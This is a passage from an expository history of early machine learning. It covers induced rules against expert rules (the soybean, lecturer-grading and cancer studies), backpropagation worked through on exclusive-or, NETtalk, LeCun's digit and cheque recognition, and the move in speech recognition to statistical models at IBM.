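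A learning program called AQ11 produced the other set of rules from 290 cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Programs in this family look for combinations of conditions that fit every training example of a disease and no example of any other disease. The researchers then ran both sets on 340 test cases. The program could offer several diagnoses for one plant if their scores were close.

| | Pathologists' rules | Induced rules |
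|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses per case | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The induced rules put the right disease first in about 88 more cases than the pathologists' rules did. In most of those cases, the pathologists' rules listed the right disease but not at the top. So the pathologists had mostly named the right symptoms, but their rules didn't rank the diseases as well. The ranking depended on a scoring scheme whose weights, 0.8 and 0.2, Michalski and colleagues had assumed. Fitting the weights to the training cases might have reduced the difference.

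A diagnosis counted as right if it agreed with the pathologists' own. The study showed that the pathologists' decisions contained knowledge missing from the rules they stated. It could not have shown that the program was better than the pathologists, since they had provided the answers.

The learned rules also depended partly on human expertise. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, object that AQ11 had been given some knowledge from experts as well as the examples. Somebody who knew plant diseases also had to choose the features. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), which describes a public version of the data donated by Ming Tan and Jeff Schlimmer, lists 35 of them, including the colour of stem cankers and whether leaf spots have yellow halos.

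Some of the induced rules look strange. One set of conditions for diagnosing purple seed stain is normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no mention of colour. Those three signs were enough to separate the disease from the others in the training data, but a pathologist would hardly describe it that way, and the rule would misclassify a new disease with the same signs.

Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on notes by Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, who could not reproduce the results for the pathologists' rules. In the public data, 144 plants were recorded as having a normal stem that had fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Two of the pathologists' rules also conflicted with the data. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot called for low rainfall, but all ten test cases had high rainfall. If the original study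 used the rule in that form, it scored the pathologists too low. But Edwards suspected that the public data differed from the original, and Bloedorn agreed, so the mismatch could be a later copying error.

The result for learning is better supported. *Large Soybean Database* reports that another learning program reached 97.1% accuracy on the public data with the same numbers of training and test cases. It also cites work on why these data are so easy to predict, so accuracy this high was not typical of diagnosis in general.

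### Students and their own rules

Ben-David and Mandel wanted a comparison in which the learner had no expert knowledge beyond the examples. They asked business students to grade 100 hypothetical lecturers, each described by ratings on four attributes, such as teaching method and attitude towards students. The ratings and the final grade had five levels each. The students then wrote down rules meant to reproduce their own grades.

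Most of the students took less than 20 minutes to grade the lecturers and more than an hour to write the rules. Of the 39 who graded the lecturers, only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction. They wrote about 13 rules each.

For each of the 14, Ben-David and Mandel fitted several models to 70% of the grades and tested them on the other 30%. They used neural networks, linear regression (a weighted sum like the checkers formula) and OLM, a program that learns from stored examples and never gives a lower grade to a lecturer who is better on every rating. They measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades. Their published averages are slightly too low, apparently because they divided the totals by 15 instead of 14, but correcting this barely changes the comparison.

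| Method | Mean squared error as printed | Recalculated for 14 students |
|---|---|---|
| Students' stated rules | 1.269 | 1.36 |
| OLM | 0.551 | 0.59 |
| Linear regression | 0.533 | 0.57 |
| Neural networks | 0.319 | 0.34 |

The neural network beat the stated rules for all 14 students, and regression beat them for 13. Most of the difference between regression and the networks came from one student, for whom regression failed badly. Without that student, the average errors are 0.35 for regression and 0.32 for the networks, so the advantage of the learned models wasn't specific to neural networks. Ben-David and Mandel note that psychologists had known since the 1970s that simple weighted sums reproduce people's judgements well.

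The students' stated rules were too inaccurate to be a demanding benchmark. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so giving every lecturer the average grade would have produced an error of about 0.98. On average, the students' rules produced a larger error. This may be partly because the rules did not cover every case. Four ratings with five levels each allow 625 combinations, and Ben-David and Mandel do not explain how they scored a lecturer whom none of a student's rules covered.

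Builders of real expert systems revised their first drafts. Experts criticised R1's output for months, for example, whereas the students never saw where their rules went wrong. The students also weren't experts, as Ben-David and Mandel acknowledge, though they had all rated real lecturers. The experiment is good evidence that people describe their own judgements badly at the first attempt, but weaker evidence of what a knowledge engineer could learn from a specialist in a year.

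### Learned rules against experts' judgement

AQ15, a later program in the same family as AQ11, had a harder test because its examples came with known outcomes. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues used records from a cancer institute in Ljubljana. They learned rules from 70% of the patients, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of four random splits.

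The learned rules predicted whether breast cancer would return with 66% accuracy, compared with 64% for five specialists. They located a primary tumour among 22 possible sites with 39% accuracy, while four cancer specialists averaged 42% and four internists 32%. These figures are for the complete rules. A shortened version for breast cancer, with two rules and seven conditions instead of the full set's 160 conditions, was 68% accurate.

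On these records, the learned rules were about as accurate as specialists. With 286 breast cancer patients and five specialists, a difference of two points could easily be chance. The researchers also note that in both tasks the recorded features were insufficient to separate the outcomes, which limited both the program and the doctors. A specialist examining a patient in person would have had more information.

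### Why industry was unconvinced

Almost a decade after the soybean study, companies still built expert systems mainly by interviewing experts. Buchanan (1989), who had helped build DENDRAL and MYCIN, thought this was a mistake, and in *Can Machine Learning Offer Anything to Expert Systems?* he tried to explain why companies did it.

Knowledge engineering was slow and prone to error, but, in Buchanan's words, it had "the outstanding virtue that it works". The slowness even helped, because it gave people time to examine their assumptions. Learning programs had worked mostly on classification, where the answer is one item from a list. That includes diagnosing a plant but not configuring a computer, so DEC had no obvious way to replace XCON's thousands of rules using ID3. Quinlan suggested that even robot planning could be recast as classification, but doing that also takes expertise.

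Many learning programs also made assumptions that business data would violate. Some needed all the examples at once, and some needed them free of errors. Quinlan shows how a single error can enlarge a decision tree. In his example, 14 Saturday mornings are each marked as suitable or unsuitable for some activity, and ID3 sorts them with a tree of eight nodes (questions and verdicts). If one morning is marked wrongly, the smallest tree that fits the data has twelve nodes.

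By 1986 Quinlan had a partial remedy, which was to make the program ignore a feature unless a statistical test strongly indicated that it was related to the verdict. In a chess task, the program then misclassified 2.6% of cases when 5% of the verdicts had random errors. The same level of error in every feature raised that figure to 11.9%, so the method coped much better with occasional wrong verdicts than with unreliable data in all the features.

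Induction had some industrial users. Kalkanis and Conroy's review of the field lists several successes, including rules for how molecules split. Quinlan mentions a letter in which Westinghouse credited a commercial descendant of ID3 with raising revenue by more than $10 million a year in its nuclear fuel business. That figure is the customer's own estimate for one application, but it is a quarter of the annual saving DEC claimed for XCON and a related system.

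Buchanan partly blamed researchers, who he thought did too much work on problems where nobody needed a program to learn. Ben-David and Mandel found his account still largely valid in the mid-1990s. They added that researchers could easily show that learning was cheaper than interviewing experts, but had given companies too little evidence on accuracy because hardly anyone had tested whether the cheaper system was as accurate.

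Buchanan was more sceptical about neural networks than about rule induction, and attributed their popularity to the appeal of "getting something for nothing". He accepted that they had had some success in perceptual tasks such as recognising characters, where there was little explicit knowledge to use. But he objected that someone had to put considerable effort into laying out a network before it could learn, and that afterwards nobody could explain why it succeeded on one case and failed on another, except by pointing to the weights.

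## What did backpropagation add in the 1980s?

The neural networks that Buchanan doubted in 1989 had hidden units, which Rosenblatt's perceptron lacked. These units sit in one or more layers between the input and the output, and they let a network compute functions that no single weighted sum can. Backpropagation gave researchers a practical way to set the weights of these units from examples.

### Why one layer is not enough

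Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit multiplies the inputs by weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t is at least 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w<sub>1</sub> is greater than t.
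- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w<sub>2</sub> is greater than t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> is at most t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so the last condition fails. Training can't solve this because no weights satisfy all the conditions.

Two hidden units solve the problem. Both add up the inputs, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other 1.5. The output is the first unit's value minus the second's.

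| Inputs | Sum | Unit with threshold 0.5 | Unit with threshold 1.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit with the lower threshold computes "or" and the other computes "and". The output is a weighted sum of these two features.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of a single layer in a 1969 book, though people still dispute how much it turned researchers away from neural networks. Hidden layers remove those limits but are harder to train. The error-correction rule in the checkers example requires a right answer, and training examples give right answers only for the output, not for the hidden units.

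### Backpropagation step by step

A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is hard to train, because a small change in a weight usually leaves its output exactly as it was. Backpropagation therefore uses units with a smooth response. The usual choice in the 1980s was the sigmoid function

s = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−E</sup>)

where E is the unit's total weighted input minus its threshold. The output s rises gradually from near 0 to near 1, and the slope of the curve at any point is s(1 − s).

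Training then repeats four steps:

1. In the forward pass, the network computes the output of every unit, layer by layer, for one example.
2. The training program compares the final output with the right answer, the target.
3. It works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each unit contributed to the error. The chain rule multiplies the effects along a path: how much a hidden unit changes the output unit's input, times how much that input changes the output.
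4. It changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

The third step gives each unit an error signal, δ:

- output unit: δ = (target − s) × s(1 − s)
- hidden unit: δ = s(1 − s) × the sum of (weight × δ) over the units it feeds into

Each weight changes by the product of the learning rate, the receiving unit's δ and the sending unit's output.

For example, sigmoids can replace the jumps in the exclusive-or network, including one at the output with a threshold of 0. For inputs 1 and 0, the hidden units have E values of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so their outputs are 0.622 and 0.378. The output unit receives the difference, 0.245 (calculated before rounding), and outputs 0.561, while the target is 1.

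The output unit's error signal is (1 − 0.561) × 0.561 × 0.439 = 0.108. Its connection from the first hidden unit has a weight of 1, so that unit's error signal is 0.622 × 0.378 × 1 × 0.108 = 0.025. The second hidden unit has a weight of −1, and its signal is −0.025. With a learning rate of 1, four weights change:

- first hidden unit to output: 1 + 0.108 × 0.622 = 1.067
- second hidden unit to output: −1 + 0.108 × 0.378 = −0.959
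- first input to first hidden unit: 1 + 0.025 × 1 = 1.025
- first input to second hidden unit: 1 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.975

The weights from the second input stay the same because that input was 0. If the thresholds also stay fixed, the network now outputs 0.578 for this example, slightly closer to 1. In practice, training adjusts the thresholds too, by the same rule.

The method's main advantage is that it needs little computation. A single backward pass finds the effect of every weight, with about as much calculation as running the network once or twice. Nudging each weight and running the network again would also find these effects, but a network with 18,000 weights would need 18,000 extra runs for every example.

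David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known with a 1986 paper in *Nature*. Several people had found it before them, and *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces the basic idea to control theory in the early 1960s. According to the 1998 paper, researchers had long expected training to get stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. In practice this was not a major problem, for reasons that were still unclear in 1998.

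### NETtalk and the rules of DECtalk

English spelling is mostly regular but has many exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". DEC, the company that used R1, made a speech synthesiser called DECtalk, which looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied hand-written rules to the rest. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) used examples to train a network called NETtalk to do the same job.

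NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and was trained to output the phoneme, or basic speech sound, of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These fed 80 hidden units and then 26 output units, which represented properties of the sound, such as where in the mouth a speaker forms it. The network had 18,629 weights, all random at the start. Sejnowski and Rosenberg took the output properties from phonetics but gave the network no pronunciation rules.

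They trained one version on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. Early in training it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After 50 passes it got 95% of the phonemes right. It got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child, which it had not trained on.

A second set of experiments used the 1,000 most common English words, many of which are irregular. Without hidden units, accuracy levelled off at 82%. With 120 hidden units, it reached 98%. Both figures are for words in the training data, so they show how well the hidden units could fit exceptions, not how well the network generalised. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg ran the larger network on a dictionary of 20,012 words without further training, it got 77% of the phonemes right. After five training passes through the dictionary, it got 90%.

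The dictionary's words average about seven letters, so if 90% of letters were right and the mistakes fell at random, fewer than half the words would be entirely right.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg used DECtalk's synthesiser to play NETtalk's output but didn't compare the network's accuracy with that of DECtalk's rules. Golding and Rosenbloom (1993), in *A Comparison of Anapron with Seven Other Name-Pronunciation Systems*, tested NETtalk against DEC's software for pronouncing names. They trained the network on 5,000 surnames and then had both systems pronounce 400 others, a quarter of them extremely rare. Fourteen listeners, who did not know which system produced each pronunciation, found 90% of DEC's acceptable and 67% of NETtalk's. Two people who read out the same names scored 93%.

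NETtalk tended to insert the sound "waa" for unusual spellings, which spoiled about one name in six. The test also favoured DEC in some ways. Its software had a dictionary and rules written specifically for names, and the listeners heard everything through DEC's synthesiser. So the result shows that a product with years of engineering behind it beat NETtalk at pronouncing surnames, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hand-written rules.

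Rules without that support could do badly. *A Comparison of Letter-to-Sound Conversion Techniques for English Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Damper, Marchand and colleagues, 1998) reported that an older published set of rules got only 25.7% of 16,280 words entirely correct. The rules used a different phoneme notation from the dictionary, which probably lowered their score. A network modelled on NETtalk, trained on half the words, got 46% of the other half right. But a program that pieced together pronunciations by analogy with known words got 63.6% from the same amount of data, so backpropagation was not the best way to learn this task.

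Learning eventually beat DECtalk's rules. In *Constructing High-Accuracy Letter-to-Phoneme Rules with Machine Learning*, Bakiri and Dietterich (2001) trained a system on 19,002 words and had three listeners compare it blind with the rules of DECtalk 3.0. Bakiri and Dietterich estimated that their system made serious errors on 16.7% of words, compared with 26.1% for DECtalk. The system built on NETtalk but used a different learning algorithm, a wider window of letters and additional hand-chosen features.

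### Reading digits and cheques

Backpropagation did better on handwriting, where people find it hard to write down what distinguishes a sloppy 4 from a 9. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained on digits from American postal codes at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In *Deep Neural Nets*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recounts that the network had about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 greyscale images of 16 × 16 pixels. He considers it the earliest practical use of a network trained by backpropagation from input to output.

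The network's layout contained knowledge about images. A stroke means much the same wherever it appears, so the network used the same small set of weights at every position, an operation called convolution. For example, sliding the pair of weights −1 and 1 along a row of five pixels, 0 0 1 1 0, gives 0, 1, 0, −1. The 1 marks where the stroke begins and the −1 marks where it ends. If the stroke moves one pixel to the left, both marks move with it.

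Shared weights also greatly reduce the number of values to learn. A network looking for one pattern of 5 × 5 pixels in a 16 × 16 image needs a unit for each of the 12 × 12 = 144 positions where the pattern fits. If each unit had its own weight for every pixel in the image, the network would need 36,864 weights, but with convolution the units share 25. Backpropagation handles sharing easily, because the change in a shared weight is the sum of the changes it would get at each position.

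People designed these small patterns by hand for a network that the Bell Labs group published in 1988. In 1989 backpropagation set the patterns instead, but people still chose the network's layout and had to supply isolated digits scaled to a standard size.

A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), reports an error rate of 1% when the system rejected about 9% of the digits as too uncertain. An American postal code has at least five digits. If rejections fell at random, the system would accept every digit in only about 62% of five-digit codes, and about one in twenty of those codes would contain an error. A sorting office could use such a system but would still need people to read the codes with rejected digits.

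Reading cheques is harder because the digits touch. The standard method was to make many possible cuts, have a recogniser score each piece, and choose the combination with the best total. But the right half of a 4 can look like a 1, and labelling thousands of such fragments by hand would be tedious and hard to do consistently. The Bell Labs researchers instead trained the system on whole strings of characters. They measured the error on the complete string and passed it back through every module, including the recogniser, a convolutional network called LeNet-5.

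The manufacturer NCR built the group's digit recognition into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to Communications of the ACM. The number of cheques they handled is unclear, because the 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues gives several million a day in its abstract but millions a month in its introduction. Either figure would make it a large commercial application.

LeCun and colleagues drew the general lesson from this work that better recognition came from "relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed heuristics". Designers of older systems spent most of their effort writing a program to extract features, and had to start again for each new task. But LeCun and colleagues also wrote that no learning method can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task. They built much of that knowledge into their own networks through the convolutional layout.

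### Networks against decision trees

In *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) compared backpropagation with ID3 and the perceptron, which has no hidden units, on ordinary classification problems. Their five data sets included soybean diseases, Shapiro's chess endgame of rook against pawn, and part of the NETtalk dictionary. The backpropagation networks had one hidden layer. The figures are the percentages of test cases each method classified correctly.

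| Task | ID3 | Perceptron | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 89.0 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| Chess endgame | 97.0 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Hearing disorders | 75.5 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Heart disease | 71.2 | 60.5 | 80.6 |
| NETtalk | 64.8 | 49.2 | 63.0 |

Backpropagation was clearly more accurate than ID3 on heart disease and somewhat more accurate on soybeans. The other differences were small. Only the heart data included numerical measurements, which might suit a network better than a tree of yes-or-no questions. However, Shavlik and colleagues cite another study in which decision trees did better on two of four numerical data sets.

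The perceptron came within about four percentage points of the best method on three of the five tasks, although it can't compute exclusive-or. In the soybean and hearing data, a weighted sum of the features separated the categories perfectly in every training set. Shavlik and colleagues suspected that this was because people had engineered the features so carefully. If so, hidden units could add little on those tasks. They made much more difference on NETtalk, where the input was plain letters.

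The NETtalk result also depended on how the answers were represented. With Sejnowski and Rosenberg's 26 output properties instead of one output for each combination of phoneme and stress, backpropagation's score rose to 72%, while ID3's stayed at about 65%. *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping* (Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri, 1995) found that ID3 could nearly match backpropagation with the addition of a simple statistical procedure. So at least on this task, backpropagation's advantage did not come from hidden units learning features useful for several outputs at once.

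### What held networks back

Backpropagation was slow. In the 1991 comparison, it took about 150 times as long to train as ID3, typically around four hours instead of a minute and a half. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's VAX-11/780 computer processed about two letters a second while training a network of 10,000 weights, so one pass through their dictionary would have taken about 20 hours. Golding and Rosenbloom gave NETtalk more than two weeks of processor time on a newer machine, and its error was still 67% above their target.

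Researchers had to choose a network's number of layers and hidden units, its learning rate and when to stop training, whereas ID3 needed few such decisions. Shavlik and colleagues called choosing the layout "much more of an art than a science". Because training was slow, a bad choice could waste days.

Most tasks also had few labelled examples. The hearing data, for instance, contained 226 cases in 24 categories. A large network can fit so few examples in many ways, most of which won't generalise. Handwriting was an exception because post offices and banks had a commercial reason to collect and label many images.

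More layers might have let networks learn more complicated features, but the error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through them, a problem known as vanishing gradients. In the exclusive-or example, it fell from 0.108 at the output to 0.025 in the hidden layer. The signal shrinks because each layer multiplies it by s(1 − s), which is never more than 0.25. If every weight is 1, a signal that passes back through ten layers along a single path shrinks to less than a millionth of its size, so the weights nearest the input hardly change. Signals from many paths add up, which can offset some of the shrinkage. Large weights can make the signal grow instead, but then the weight changes may become too big to be useful.

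NETtalk was too shallow for this to matter much, and extra depth helped it only a little. Without further training, a version with two hidden layers got 80% of the dictionary's phonemes right, compared with 77% for a version with one hidden layer and about the same number of weights. Researchers therefore had little reason to struggle with ten layers.

They also had easier methods, such as the support vector machine, which became popular in the 1990s. It looks for the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. It can draw curved boundaries by using combinations of the inputs. For example, a weighted sum can compute exclusive-or if it also includes the product of the two inputs: x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A mathematical shortcut called a kernel lets the machine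 use a huge number of such combinations without calculating each one.

The user still has to choose the kernel and a few settings, but once these are fixed, training has no local minima worse than the global one. Two runs on the same data therefore give the same boundary, whereas a network's result can depend on its random starting weights. On the small data sets common at the time, support vector machines often did as well as networks with much less trouble. Digit reading was again an exception, and in 1998 LeCun and colleagues found that convolutional networks outperformed all the other methods they tested on it. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a much larger convolutional network.

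## How did speech recognition come to rely on training?

Recognising speech is harder than classifying a small image of one handwritten digit, because speakers leave no gaps between most words and neighbouring sounds run together. A program has to work out where each word begins and ends as well as which word it is. In 1971 DARPA, then called ARPA, began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech.

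Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list the programme's unusually precise goals in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. The language could be highly artificial, but a system should handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. Processing should take only a few times as long as the speech itself on a computer that could perform 100 million instructions a second.

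### Hearsay-II and Harpy

Carnegie Mellon University built the two most accurate systems. Both answered spoken queries about a collection of documents, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", using the same 1,011-word vocabulary and grammar.

Hearsay-II divided its knowledge among separate programs called knowledge sources. For example, one proposed words that fitted the syllables, and another checked whether a sequence of words was grammatical. Each source had a condition and an action, like a production rule. The sources exchanged results through a shared memory, the blackboard, which held competing guesses about sounds, syllables, words and phrases. If the speaker could have said "till" or "tell", and then "rings" or "brings", the blackboard could hold all four words until the grammar or the rest of the sentence showed which were right.

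Every guess had a credibility rating, and a scheduler ran the most promising step next. In one experiment, this ordering cut the share of sentences with at least one wrong word from 48% to 29% and more than halved the processing time. But the stage that proposed words from the sound found only about 75% of the words spoken, and its ratings placed a correct word, on average, between fourth and fifth among some 20 competitors.

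Harpy combined most of its knowledge in advance. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. The resulting network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Every path through it represented a permitted sentence, so Harpy recognised speech by finding the path that best matched the sound.

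Harpy found that path by beam search. It worked through the recording from left to right, kept every path whose score was close to the current best, and dropped the rest. It kept many paths where the sound was ambiguous and few where one path was clearly ahead. It typically compared only about 3% of the nodes with the sound.

The table gives the results from 1976, including those for systems from two other contractors, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation (SDC). The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows next.

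| System | Sentences misinterpreted | Branching factor | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 33 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% with Harpy's grammar, 26% with a harder one | 33 and 46 | 85 |
| BBN's HWIM | 56% | 196 | 500 |
| SDC's system | 76% | 105 | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the goals. It was more accurate than Hearsay-II on the same test, but the BBN and SDC systems had different tasks, so their error rates are not comparable with the others. Branching factors don't reliably correct for this difference. Suppose a four-word sentence has one possible word in each of the first three places and 97 in the last. The average branching factor is 25, but only 97 sentences are possible, as many as there would be with about three choices at every word. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls the branching factor a "false measure". His group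 at IBM replaced it with perplexity, which in this example would be about three.

Hearsay-II's 9% error rate is also uncertain. A slightly later version had the same rate on 23 new sentences from one speaker, so it got two wrong. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports 16% for the same simple grammar on about 100 sentences, although these came from the training data. Reddy gives Harpy's word error rate as 3%. The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), reports that Harpy got 91% of sentences right. This is consistent with Harpy misinterpreting 5% of sentences, since a sentence with a wrong word can still produce the right query.

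Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, suggested three reasons for Harpy's higher accuracy. Harpy ran fast enough to keep paths that looked weak at first but turned out to be right, it had better rules for word boundaries, and its developers had tuned it much more. The last two reasons have little to do with the choice between Hearsay-II's blackboard and Harpy's network.

Harpy's network came from Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Dragon searched every path through the network and attached a probability to each step. Over a range of tasks it got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for the first Hearsay system, but ran about five to ten times slower. Harpy kept the network and dropped the step probabilities. Jelinek considers Dragon "clearly the best" of the ARPA recognisers. That is hard to reconcile with Harpy's results, but Dragon was closer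 to the method that later became dominant.

### IBM's formula

IBM started its own speech group in 1972, and Jelinek, an information theorist, took charge of it that summer. According to him, the company did so partly because it worried that customers would stop wanting better computers once theirs were powerful enough, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of computing.

The group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recorded sound A, the program should choose the words W that are most probable, which means maximising P(W | A). By Bayes' theorem,

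P(W | A) = P(W) × P(A | W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and maximise P(W) × P(A | W). IBM called the part that estimates P(W) the language model and the part that estimates P(A | W) the acoustic model.

Suppose a recording could be either of two phrases:

| Words W | P(W) | P(A given W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise speech | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.0010 | 1.0 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
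| wreck a nice beach | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.0012 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |

The sound fits "wreck a nice beach" 20% better than "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" 100 times as often. The program multiplies fit by frequency and chooses "recognise speech" because its result is about 83 times as large.

Hearsay-II also combined evidence from sound and language, but it merged the ratings with improvised formulas. BBN's HWIM already used Bayes' theorem to combine ratings from its hand-built parts. IBM went further and estimated the probabilities themselves from data. Bayes' theorem made this practical because IBM could train the two models separately, the language model on ordinary text and the acoustic model on transcribed recordings.

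### Hidden Markov models

To estimate P(A | W), IBM's program first turned the recording into a string of symbols, one for each hundredth of a second. The symbols came from an alphabet of 200 typical sounds, which another program had extracted from recorded speech.

A hidden Markov model gives the probability that a word produces a particular string of symbols. Each of its states stands roughly for part of a speech sound. At every time step the model emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its state, then either stays in that state or moves to the next. Staying longer corresponds to drawing out the sound, so one model covers fast and slow speakers. The states are hidden because the recording reveals only the symbols.

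Take a word with two states and an alphabet of two symbols, *a* and *b*. State 1 emits *a* with probability 0.8, and state 2 emits *b* with probability 0.7. After each symbol, the model stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.4. Once in state 2, it stays there. If it starts in state 1 and ends in state 2, it can produce the string *a a b* in two ways:

- states 1, 1, 2: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.108
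- states 1, 2, 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.067

The total, 0.175, is the probability of this string given the word. A long recording has too many paths to list, so IBM's search used a version of the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best path into each state at each time step.

Training doesn't require anyone to mark where one sound ends and the next begins. The program starts with rough probabilities and uses them to calculate each possible path's share of the total probability for each recording. In the example, the first path's share is 62%, so the middle *a* counts as 0.62 of an emission from state 1 and 0.38 of an emission from state 2. After going through all the recordings, the program uses these fractional counts to calculate new probabilities, and it repeats the process until the probabilities settle.

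### Where the text came from

IBM's first test sentences, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol," came from an artificial grammar, so P(W) followed directly from that grammar. Around 1978 the group moved on to real business correspondence, which had no such grammar. Jelinek recalls that the linguist Stan Petrick had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did.

The group counted words instead. Its trigram model estimated the probability of each word from the two before it. Predicting language from short sequences was already an old idea. Xiaochang Li recounts in *Read an Excerpt from “Divination Engines”* that the mathematician Andrei Markov tested his theory of chains in 1913 by predicting successive letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

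A trigram model needs a lot of text, and in the 1970s little text existed in machine-readable form. IBM's largest source was a collection of legal documents. According to Communications of the ACM, the company had transcribed 100 million words of these documents while defending itself in antitrust cases.

Even that was far too little to cover every case. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and 100 million words of text can contain fewer than 0.1% of them. With raw counts, every other sequence would have a probability of zero, and the recogniser could never output it however clearly someone spoke. So the group mixed three estimates:

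P = λ<sub>3</sub> × trigram frequency + λ<sub>2</sub> × word-pair frequency + λ<sub>1</sub> × single-word frequency

The three λ values add up to 1, and the program fits them to data. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a trigram never occurs in the text, but its third word follows its second 1% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all words, the estimate is 0 + 0.003 + 0.0001 = 0.0031.

The resulting system, Tangora, transcribed sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary by 1984. Users had to pause between words and train it on their own voices. Jelinek says it ran essentially in real time, but *Communications of the ACM* says a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) describes a later real-time version with a 20,000-word vocabulary that needed about 20 minutes of speech from each new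 user.

The system still relied on linguistic knowledge, although Jelinek joked that it improved every time he fired a linguist. People supplied a dictionary that spelled out each word as a sequence of sounds from a set of about 50 basic ones. The group also knew that neighbouring sounds affect each other, so it modelled each sound together with the one before and the one after. That gave 50<sup>3</sup> = 125,000 combinations, too many to train separately, so the program used decision trees to group similar ones.

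Adding parts of speech to the language model had not helped, but the group did not give up on grammar. In 1987 it paid for a large collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand, from which it hoped to learn a better model.

### How shared tests helped

IBM worked on general dictation when most American laboratories avoided it. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had published a letter that compared speech researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He argued that a machine could not transcribe speech in general without a native speaker's knowledge of the language. Liberman (2010) says in *Fred Jelinek* that after the letter most other researchers kept to small problems or left the field.

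Pierce also complained that researchers built elaborate systems and learned nothing definite from them. IBM's group met that objection by comparing methods on fixed training and test data, using a score that a computer could calculate. For transcription, the usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. A program that transcribes "recognise speech" as "wreck a nice beach" gets two words wrong and adds two, so its error rate is 200%.

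When DARPA started a new speech programme in 1986, its manager, Charles Wayne, made all participating groups use the same data and scoring method. Some researchers complained that it felt like going back to kindergarten. But Liberman argues that shared tests made it easier for newcomers to join and let many small improvements accumulate. They also gave sponsors evidence of steady progress before anyone had a successful product.

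The tests suited statistical methods well. A group with a trainable model could fit it to the shared data and measure the effect of each change, while a group with rules had to inspect the errors and write more rules. Green (2026), reviewing Li's history of the field in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, reports Li's view that statistical systems spread partly because they were the easiest to test. That is a serious objection for tasks such as understanding, where a score may miss much of what matters, but less so for dictation, where users mostly want the right words.

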